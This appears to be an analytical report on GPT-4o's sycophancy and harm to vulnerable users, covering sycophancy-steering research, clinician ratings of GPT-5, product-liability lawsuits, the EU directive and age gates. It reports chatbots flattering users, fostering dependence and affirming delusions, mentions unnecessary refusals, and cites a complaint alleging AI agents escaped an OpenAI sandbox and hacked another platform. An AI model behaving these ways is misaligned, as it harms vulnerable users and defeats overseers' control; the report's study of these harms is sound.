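*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that steering a model's emotional intensity fairly steadily changed how often it agreed with users' opinions, while steering between positive and negative emotion had less consistent effects. A developer might therefore be able to make a model less sycophantic by reducing its emotional intensity, while keeping it kind. But the Claude results linked calm, a low-intensity emotion, with more sycophancy, so the finding may not hold for every model.

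*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two open models towards sceptical roles, using ready-made patterns recorded while a model played each role. This reduced sycophancy about as well as a method designed for that purpose.

The experiments on intensity and sceptical roles measured whether a model is more likely to give an answer that agrees with the user. Neither measured whether a lonely person still found the steered model comforting, or whether someone with a delusion became less convinced of it. Developers have several promising controls, but nobody has yet shown that these controls would have kept what Estrella valued in GPT-4o and removed what harmed others.

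### GPT-5 and what users lost

GPT-4o's successors are a more direct test, because OpenAI wanted to keep users happy while making the chatbot safer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the first GPT-5 gave at least 25 percent fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The company then worked with more than 170 clinicians on an update, which it described in October 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the updated model's answers with GPT-4o's in deliberately difficult conversations. An automated test measured how often the update and the previous GPT-5 each followed OpenAI's guidelines.

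| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Previous GPT-5, automated score | Updated GPT-5, automated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

In the first row, failures on the automated test fell from 73 to 8 percent, a drop of almost nine tenths, while the clinicians found only 39 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o gave. The two comparisons use different older models, and perhaps different conversations. But OpenAI also used the guidelines behind the automated test to train the model, so the clinicians' ratings are probably the better guide. The clinicians disagreed with one another on roughly a quarter of the answers, which suggests that even experts have no settled view of the right response.

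The update removed about half of GPT-4o's undesired answers in these hard cases, according to the clinicians' ratings. This is considerable evidence that the harm could be reduced. It is weaker evidence that the harm could be separated from the benefits, because OpenAI did not publish a matching measure of what users lost.

Describing the loss, one former user quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Others found the newer models distant and blamed the added guardrails. OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 adjustable warmth in response to such complaints, but admitted that it still had to deal with unnecessary refusals and preachy answers.

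Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills. She expected some GPT-4o users to grieve for the model as they would for a friend. Withdrawing a model can therefore cause distress that the developer could have avoided by making users less likely to become attached to it before its release, when nobody yet relied on it.

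Some protections seem to have little downside for users. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT safety summaries, which help it recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. That result covers ordinary use, though, and the people who miss GPT-4o most were often having very different conversations.

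### Why vetting for intent does not help

Before the April 2025 update, most of the safety tests that could stop a launch checked for harm by malicious users. Such tests suit a model that could help somebody make a weapon, because the developer can refuse the request, ban the account or ask for proof that the person works in a laboratory.

A GPT-4o user in trouble would pass all of those checks. He has no bad intentions, he is who he claims to be, and he may be paying for the model because he likes it. To protect him, the developer would have to judge how vulnerable he is, which can change from month to month. Age checks, which OpenAI was introducing at the time, do not protect vulnerable adults.

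OpenAI chose to monitor conversations instead of screening users, and ChatGPT began moving sensitive conversations to safer models. This could isolate the harm by restricting GPT-4o only when a user seemed to be in danger, leaving everyone else with the model they had chosen. But the switch may come too late for someone whose delusion grows slowly. It also removes the benefit along with the risk for people like Estrella, who valued GPT-4o most in sensitive conversations.

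It also matters ethically that users chose GPT-4o. Unlike the victim of a cyberattack, who never agreed to the risk, an adult who chooses a flattering chatbot has some claim to decide for himself. That claim is weaker when he doesn't understand the danger, and GPT-4o's users had no reliable figures on it. It weakens further once he becomes delusional, because the illness affects the judgement he needs to stop. Other people can also be harmed, as the lawsuit over a killing alleges.

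### The balance experts would accept

Cooper and colleagues asked 24 experts what it would take to design a chatbot for mental well-being responsibly. The experts came from medicine, health policy, ethics, law and technology. The researchers also examined more than 100 policy documents, and arrived at four comparisons:

| The chatbot resembles | What its maker promises |
|---|---|
| An over-the-counter drug | Relief for people with a specific condition |
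| A primary care provider | Effective treatment, or referral to somebody who can give it |
| A nutritional supplement | A proven ingredient, but no particular result |
| A yoga instructor | Guidance that may help, with no guarantee |

The experts wanted a chatbot's risks to be in proportion to the benefits its maker guarantees. They also wanted the maker to identify an "active ingredient", a proven way the product helps, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Ordinary ChatGPT has none when people use it to relax. Several experts compared products without one to social media, whose makers discovered only later that anger and polarisation kept people engaged. The warning applies to GPT-4o because OpenAI trained it on what people preferred without establishing why the model made them feel better.

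The clinicians among them insisted on a proper assessment of suicide risk and a guaranteed referral to care, and thought that displaying a crisis line's number would not be enough. One participant doubted that warning labels would change people's behaviour, and pointed out that people eat potato chips with the nutrition label in front of them.

The experts disagreed about whether benefits to many people can justify a severe risk to a few. Most of those from medicine, health policy and health technology thought they can. A psychiatric nurse cited lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. She discusses that risk with her patients, who may reasonably prefer it to the illness. Experts from ethics and design were more reluctant. One described a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot that had caused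 most people no trouble, and asked whether counting outcomes across a population was "the best we can do".

The study cannot settle that disagreement, and by design it excluded patients and users, who might weigh the risks differently. But even the experts who accept the comparison with lamotrigine would have struggled to approve GPT-4o. Regulators know roughly how often the drug helps and how often it injures, a prescriber explains both, and the patient can stop taking it when a rash appears. OpenAI had neither rate for GPT-4o, and people could use the model without going through a clinician.

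A very strict standard can also do harm. Woebot, an older therapy chatbot that followed fixed rules and operated in more than 120 countries, closed while seeking FDA approval. Cooper and colleagues attribute the closure partly to the FDA, which had not worked out how to regulate such a product, and partly to competition from newer chatbots that never applied for approval. If regulators demand clinical trials only from products that call themselves therapy, people in distress may end up using general-purpose chatbots that nobody has tested as treatment.

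## Lawsuits that call chatbots defective products

No regulator had to approve GPT-4o before its release, so American courts are examining the model afterwards, in lawsuits by users and bereaved families. Before a court can call a chatbot defective, it must decide that the chatbot is a product, because product liability law does not cover services. The complaint must be about the chatbot's design and not just the words it produced, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution may protect as speech. The plaintiff must prove that the design caused the injury. In many states the plaintiff must also show that a safer design was available, which is hard if nobody can separate the harm from the benefit.

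### What the judge decided in Garcia

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a valid legal claim.

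The defendants argued that the app was a service. Conway treated it as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The design claims were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. The other claims concerned what the characters had said about sex and suicide.

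On free speech, Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they are, though she left the question open. The free-speech organisation FIRE calls her analysis cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

Conway did not decide whether the app was defective, whether it caused the boy's death or whether a safer version was possible. The parties settled before a jury could decide these questions, and other courts do not have to follow her ruling. The law professor Eric Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

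Still, according to *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026), the ruling lets plaintiffs challenge particular features without first proving that software in general is a product. A company can add a reporting button without spoiling an app like Character.AI, but removing the human mannerisms would take away much of what users come for. A plaintiff who sues over the missing button avoids the problem of inseparable harm but must prove that the button would have made a difference.

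### Raine and the other California cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI denied responsibility and, in its answer to the court, which Futurism quotes, attributed the harm at least partly to the boy's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Misuse is a much weaker defence when the maker could have foreseen it, and a maker can easily foresee that unhappy teenagers will confide in a friendly chatbot.

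In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raine case with eleven others as Proceeding No. 5431. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned, so the parties could not argue over whether the complaints were legally sound during that time. The *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, describes the cases as arising from GPT-4o.

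The lawyers who asked for the coordination alleged that OpenAI had fostered psychological dependence by having ChatGPT remember intimate details, imitate human empathy, affirm users' emotions, keep conversations going and be available at any hour. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court accepts that description, the product liability claims could fail before anyone examines ChatGPT's design.

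Four more people sued on October 14, 2026, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the proceeding. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether GPT-4o was defective.

### Proving the cause

A chatbot can be badly designed without having caused a particular death. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 100,000 vulnerable users would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot, and 13 would with it. The chatbot would account for three of every 13 deaths, so statistics alone could not show that it more likely than not caused any one of them. To show that, the chatbot would have to more than double the risk.

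The families have better evidence than statistics, because ChatGPT keeps records of conversations. A transcript can show that the model encouraged a plan or failed to direct someone to help, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. California courts ask whether the design was a substantial factor in the harm, so an earlier illness does not automatically defeat a claim.

Causation is harder to prove when a user injures someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

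### Finding a safer design

Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, lists feasible alternative design among the principles that still limit these lawsuits. If OpenAI persuaded a court that the same trait made GPT-4o both comforting and harmful, the plaintiff would probably lose in a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, however serious the harm. The inseparability of benefit and harm, which is a reason to withhold a model from release, would then protect its developer from liability.

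That defence is weaker in California. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering, a 1978 state Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. If the product is too complex for consumers to have useful expectations, the court compares its risks and benefits. The plaintiff then has to prove only that the design caused the injury, and the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

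This matters a great deal for GPT-4o because nobody has reliably counted its benefits and harms. Missing evidence hurts the plaintiff in a state that requires an alternative design, but in California it hurts OpenAI, which is also best placed to collect the evidence.

A safer design can still carry some risk, and it can use the same model. A plaintiff could propose that, once ChatGPT detects a crisis, it stop using its memory of personal details, or end the conversation and refer the user to a person. Most users would lose little from such changes. But the plaintiff would have to show that the feature contributed to the harm, and a version without memory might have agreed with the same delusion. If the jury concludes that the warm, agreeable manner caused the harm, the plaintiff has to propose a safer version of that manner that is still worth having.

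GPT-5 is an obvious candidate for a safer alternative design. Clinicians rated its October 2025 update, and the improvement over GPT-4o was large enough to interest a jury. But the timing is a problem, because Adam Raine died about four months before GPT-5 came out, and courts generally ask what the maker could have done when it sold the product.

The plaintiffs could answer that OpenAI did not need new science to make GPT-5 safer. It could probably have done much of the work with clinicians earlier, and it could certainly have tested for sycophancy before the April 2025 update. Since Ault v. International Harvester in 1974, California has let juries in strict liability cases consider a maker's later safety improvements. Federal courts generally do not allow them as proof of a defect, though a plaintiff may use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the maker disputes it.

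Citing an older model as the safer alternative would avoid the problem of dates. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who killed himself, blame ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). OpenAI could clearly build the previous version, because it was already selling it. The Shamblins would still need evidence that the older model handled conversations like Zane's better, and that keeping it would not have meant giving up too many of GPT-4o's other improvements.

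Any replacement must also keep enough of the original model's benefits. OpenAI praised its newer models when it retired GPT-4o, and plaintiffs can cite that praise to argue that the safer model was an adequate substitute. To rebut them, OpenAI would have to agree with the thousands of users who insisted that nothing could replace GPT-4o. That argument might win in states that require an alternative design, but in California OpenAI would still have to justify the model's overall balance of benefits and risks. Outside court, the same argument would support the premise that nobody could isolate the harm.

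Plaintiffs do not need a perfect substitute, though. A design can be a reasonable alternative even if some customers like it less.

### Tracing an answer to a design choice

Developers may also argue that the usual analysis of design defects does not suit language models. A model computes its sentences from billions of parameters rather than repeating text an engineer wrote, and often nobody can explain why it gave one answer instead of another. National Law Review describes the resulting defence, which is that a specific output has no link to any identifiable piece of programming.

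In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) replies that people make deliberate choices at every stage. They decide what the training should reward, which data to use, who may use the model and with what safeguards, and, after release, how to respond to signs of harm. Hilbert would trace the harm to these choices and assign responsibility to each person or company according to how specific their intention was and how far they could foresee the result.

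GPT-4o suits this approach well. OpenAI believed that rewarding thumbs-up ratings had helped make the April 2025 update sycophantic. A plaintiff who complains about that tendency does not have to explain why the model wrote a particular sentence, just as the owner of a car that pulls to the left does not have to explain a particular swerve. Experts could train two versions of a model that differ in one choice and compare how often each gives harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues made a similar comparison between warm and cold training. The defence's expert could argue, as Shi and colleagues did, that much of the damage came from retraining in general.

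The defence is more convincing when nobody rewarded the model's behaviour and differently trained models behave the same way. Hilbert's method identifies who made a choice, but it does not establish that another choice would have been safer at a tolerable cost. The paper lists proving fault inside an opaque model as an unsolved problem.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would relieve plaintiffs of part of this burden. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that courts rely mainly on negligence. If a model behaves much as a criminal would, or clearly performs less safely than people may legitimately expect, the plaintiff could go before a jury without further proof of carelessness. Product liability already has a similar rule for malfunctions.

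This would help most with flagrant cases, such as a model that urges somebody to commit suicide, and less with months of ordinary flattery. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since their findings may become evidence against them. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work in advance.

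### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles some of these questions. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It does not treat information as a product, so courts may still have to separate a chatbot's design from the content of its answers. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may protect a volunteer who publishes a model but probably not a company that does so as part of its business.

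A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. An injured person can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, and does not have to propose a safer design.

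A better product does not by itself make an older one defective, so a European claimant could not win merely by pointing to GPT-5, though its performance might help to show how much safety users could reasonably expect. The developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, but member states may remove that defence. The defence would be hard to use for sycophancy, because researchers had described the problem before GPT-4o came out.

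The directive is stricter on companies that argue nobody can trace an output. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The court then presumes that point unless the company disproves it.

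Member states had until the same December date to write these rules into national law. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot sue a private company directly under the directive. Older products, including the original GPT-4o, remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

### State suits over false safety claims

American states have mostly chosen claims that do not depend on finding a safer design. The main differences are these:

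| Claim | What the plaintiff mainly has to show | Safer design required? |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design was too dangerous and caused an injury | In many states |
| Failure to warn | An adequate warning would have prevented the injury | No |
| Deceptive practices | The company misled consumers | No |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with public health or safety | No |

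Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation, and one for public nuisance. The state could therefore still win on other counts if a court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

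On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. They point to its app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over, and to its unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also cite the chatbot's sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged.

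If the states won on deception, that would be little evidence about whether OpenAI should have released GPT-4o, because a company can deceive people about a product that nobody could have made safer. If OpenAI had sold GPT-4o with a frank account of its dangers, the states' main charge would have been much weaker, but the model would have been just as dangerous to anyone who ignored the warning.

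The eight states want orders that go much further. They have asked the courts to fine OpenAI and to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In September, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*. The judge had not ruled by mid-November.

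OpenAI told Florida that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It also wants safety rules to cover the whole industry instead of one company. It told the eight states that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Such improvements may weaken the case for a court order, which governs future conduct, but they do not excuse earlier false claims.

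### A request to stop frontier development

The broadest attempt to make companies withhold models came on November 12, 2026, when Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

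The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property, including computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence. No defendant had filed a response by November 13.

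Their central factual claim resembles the second premise of the argument for withholding. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems". It cites an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. It also quotes executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

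The July incident is much better evidence than the quotations because it shows a present failure of control. An executive's guess about future AI does not establish that any particular model is too dangerous to build or sell. The incident also explains why the plaintiffs want to stop development and not only release. The agents escaped from inside OpenAI, so withholding a model from the public would not have prevented the attack.

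The plaintiffs must also show that they themselves lost money or property. They claim that they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory from a doctors' association in 2023, so the plaintiffs may be able to meet this requirement.

The remedy is harder to justify. Toke's objection to judging whole categories of product in court applies strongly here, because the judge would hear from only roughly nine organisations about technology that more than a billion people use. An order would also leave Moonshot and other developers outside the case free to continue, and the best open models are only months behind. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside checks on the environments where companies test their agents, would address the July failure more directly and preserve more of the benefit.

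## Age gating at Character.AI and ChatGPT

Keeping a product away from the people it is most likely to hurt is a much narrower remedy than halting development. After lawsuits over harm to minors, Character.AI and OpenAI adopted age gates, which check or estimate a person's age to decide which version of a product they get. Character.AI barred minors from its main feature, while OpenAI gave them a more restricted version of ChatGPT.

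### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). About 10 percent of the app's 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Until the cutoff, minors could chat for up to two hours a day. Afterwards they could still generate images and reread old chats, but not start new ones (EMARKETER, *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*).

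The company explained that people had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", which comes close to conceding that filters cannot isolate the harm. A filter can block a sexual scene, but it cannot keep a teenager from becoming attached to a character without spoiling the long, personal conversations people use the app for. So Character.AI tried to isolate the harm by user instead of by content.

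Character.AI tried to identify minors partly by which characters they chose to talk to, and immediately moved anyone it classed as under 18 to the restricted version. According to PiunikaWeb, an adult could appeal by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company, and then a government ID if the selfie was inconclusive. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) also reported questions about whether the age checks would work.

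### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began using age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, describe the process:

1. A new user states an age. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 gets the teen version.
2. For other accounts, a prediction model considers the stated age, how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the general topics of conversation.
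3. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, the account moves to the teen version. OpenAI also defaults to the safer version when it is not confident or lacks information.
4. An adult whom the system has moved by mistake receives an email and can send Persona a live selfie or a photo of a government ID. Some countries require both.
5. Persona tells OpenAI the person's date of birth or estimated age, but does not pass on the images, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

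An adult who ignores the email can keep using ChatGPT with the teen restrictions. Predictions can also change, so someone may lose the adult version after months of using it.

The appeal works much better for adults mistaken for minors than for minors mistaken for adults. A restricted adult knows about the mistake and has a reason to fix it. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult receives no email about it and has little reason to complain. His parents cannot verify his age for him, and OpenAI advises them to talk to him about completing the check himself.

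Selfie checks are also unreliable for users close to the age cutoff. When the US standards agency NIST tested face-based age estimators in 2024, even good ones were wrong by about three years on average, which is enough to mistake a 17-year-old for an adult.

### Adult mode and the 12 percent error

OpenAI wanted the age gate partly so it could loosen the rules for adults. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. When critics objected, he compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025).

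In December OpenAI expected to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. The mode would have allowed sexual text but not images, voice or video. In January OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, and all eight researchers and experts on the council opposed the plan. The company postponed the launch in early March, and later that month the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the project indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that adult mode still had no launch date.

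One problem was that the gate leaked. At one point OpenAI's system classed about 12 percent of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would treat

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

of them as adults. Not all of them would have looked for erotica, and the error rate may have fallen since. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. But even an error rate of 1 percent would have let in a million minors.

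OpenAI could catch more minors by giving the teen version to more users whose age is uncertain, but it would then restrict more adults. Suppose 100 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are minors, and the system scores each account from 0 to 100, with higher scores for users who seem younger. Every account at or above a chosen threshold gets the teen version. The 12 percent below is the reported figure, and the other percentages are invented.

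| Threshold | Minors treated as adults | Adults given the teen version |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 million (20%) | 14 million (2%) |
| 50 | 12 million (12%) | 35 million (5%) |
| 30 | 5 million (5%) | 105 million (15%) |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 puts another 7 million minors in the teen version, but also another 70 million adults. At 30, more than half of the people in the teen version are adults. Moving the threshold can reduce the number of missed minors or the number of restricted adults only by increasing the other, while a better estimator could reduce both.

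Appeals make a low threshold easier to defend. If nine in ten of the 105 million restricted adults verified their ages, only 10.5 million would stay restricted. But the other 94.5 million would have had to send a contractor a picture of their face or their ID to regain full access.

The harm from misjudging a user's age also depends on what the age gate blocks. An adult whom Character.AI mistakes for a minor loses the app's main feature, while one whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor can still use it to write code or plan a holiday. OpenAI can therefore restrict accounts of uncertain age with less harm to adults.

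OpenAI could have required an ID from everyone who wanted erotica and used age prediction only for the ordinary chatbot. The 12 percent error would then have mattered much less, because a minor classified as an adult would still have needed an ID to get erotica. Some teenagers would have borrowed one, and many adults would probably not have bothered to show theirs.

### Adults behind a perfect gate

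The council also objected that erotic chats could make adults emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member cited people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot and warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI employees worried that users might chat compulsively, drift towards more extreme material, and replace real relationships with the chatbot, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

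Age gates don't address this objection, because even a perfect one admits every adult, including those most likely to become dependent. Zane Shamblin, whose parents blame GPT-4o for his death, was 23. Age is a reasonable basis for restricting sexual material, but it poorly predicts who will form a harmful attachment.

The objection about adults seems to have mattered to OpenAI. According to the Financial Times report, the company wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which better age checks would not supply. Beyond safety concerns, investors thought the project offered too little reward for its risk, and some employees doubted that it fitted the company's mission.

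Altman's reply about the moral police has the same weakness as the argument for letting adults choose GPT-4o, because users would have had no reliable figures on how often such chats lead to dependence.

### What changes for a teenager

The January restrictions covered graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme dieting. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026, added more learning tools and stricter rules about how the chatbot interacts with users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings.

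ChatGPT's Study Mode gives hints and questions instead of finished answers. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can block ChatGPT at certain hours, schedule Study Mode, and receive alerts about possible self-harm or eating disorders, but they cannot read the conversations.

OpenAI argues in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that teenagers should get a separate version of ChatGPT rather than be banned from it. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week, and compares a ban to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. This is a good argument for letting teenagers use a homework helper, but a much weaker one for letting them use an app built around invented companions. The campaign group Fairplay (2025) wanted OpenAI to prove ChatGPT safe for minors before aiming it at them.

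A teen version also has to work for the teenagers who are correctly identified, whereas a ban on minors leaves them with no conversation that could go wrong.

### Tests of the teen version

The nonprofit Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts shortly before the August launch, and repeated the same prompts afterwards. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, covers more than 4,000 prompts. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. These are the results for 13-year-olds' accounts:

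| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The clinicians thought much of the advice was sound, and some of it better than before. But the share of answers to prompts about suicide and self-harm that named a hotline fell from 88 to 77 percent. The tests were weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the difference.

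ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play before and after the launch, and its friendly manner hardly changed. When a tester wrote that their friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me" in both rounds of testing. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that parents would not notice how little had changed.

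The parental alerts often failed in testing. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, but some test accounts had been linked for longer. Two alerts arrived within an hour for an account that testers had used for weeks.

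Common Sense Media also tried to trigger the age gate. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from parents. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that age in its answers, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

This appears to be the only independent test of ChatGPT's age prediction, and it used too few accounts to estimate an error rate. The accounts were also new, while the system relies partly on habits that build up over time. Still, when the user of an account registered to a 19-year-old claims to be 13, the user's age is surely in doubt, and OpenAI had promised to default to the safer version in such cases. Torney complains in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that the company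 has not published its rates of false positives and false negatives. It is also unclear what happens when a teenager logs out, a gap that Torney and Radesky raised on launch day in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

No published study appears to show that either company's age gate has reduced suicide, self-harm or dependence among teenagers. Common Sense Media measured how the product answered adults posing as teenagers, but not what happened to its users. Character.AI's ban ended one kind of conversation for the minors it identified. Others may have passed as adults or moved to another chatbot, much as children got hold of magnets labelled for adults.

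Josh Golin, Fairplay's director, told Engadget that OpenAI should have tried features such as the alerts with a smaller group first and checked whether the teenagers fared better. OpenAI introduced the teen features gradually, so for a few weeks it could have gathered better evidence by comparing teenagers who had them with similar ones who were still waiting.

### Laws on age checks

California's SB 243 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, but not customer-service bots, according to Technology Law's *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot Safety*. The law does not require age checks, and some of its duties, such as regular reminders to take a break, apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor. Operators therefore have some reason to avoid learning users'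 ages.

A second California law, AB 1043, reduces that incentive. As passed, it requires device makers and app stores, starting in January 2027, to let parents enter a child's age and to send the age range to apps. The law treats a developer that receives this information as knowing the user's age. Engadget's *California enacts age-gate law for app stores* reports that nobody has to upload an ID and that OpenAI, Google and Meta supported the bill. The law will not help much when a teenager borrows an adult's laptop.

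Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025 because he feared it would "effectively ban" minors from using the technology (quoted in a California Legislature analysis). He promised to work on another bill in 2026. On September 10, 2026, he signed a set of child-safety laws that includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

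Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI announced its ban. The bill would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

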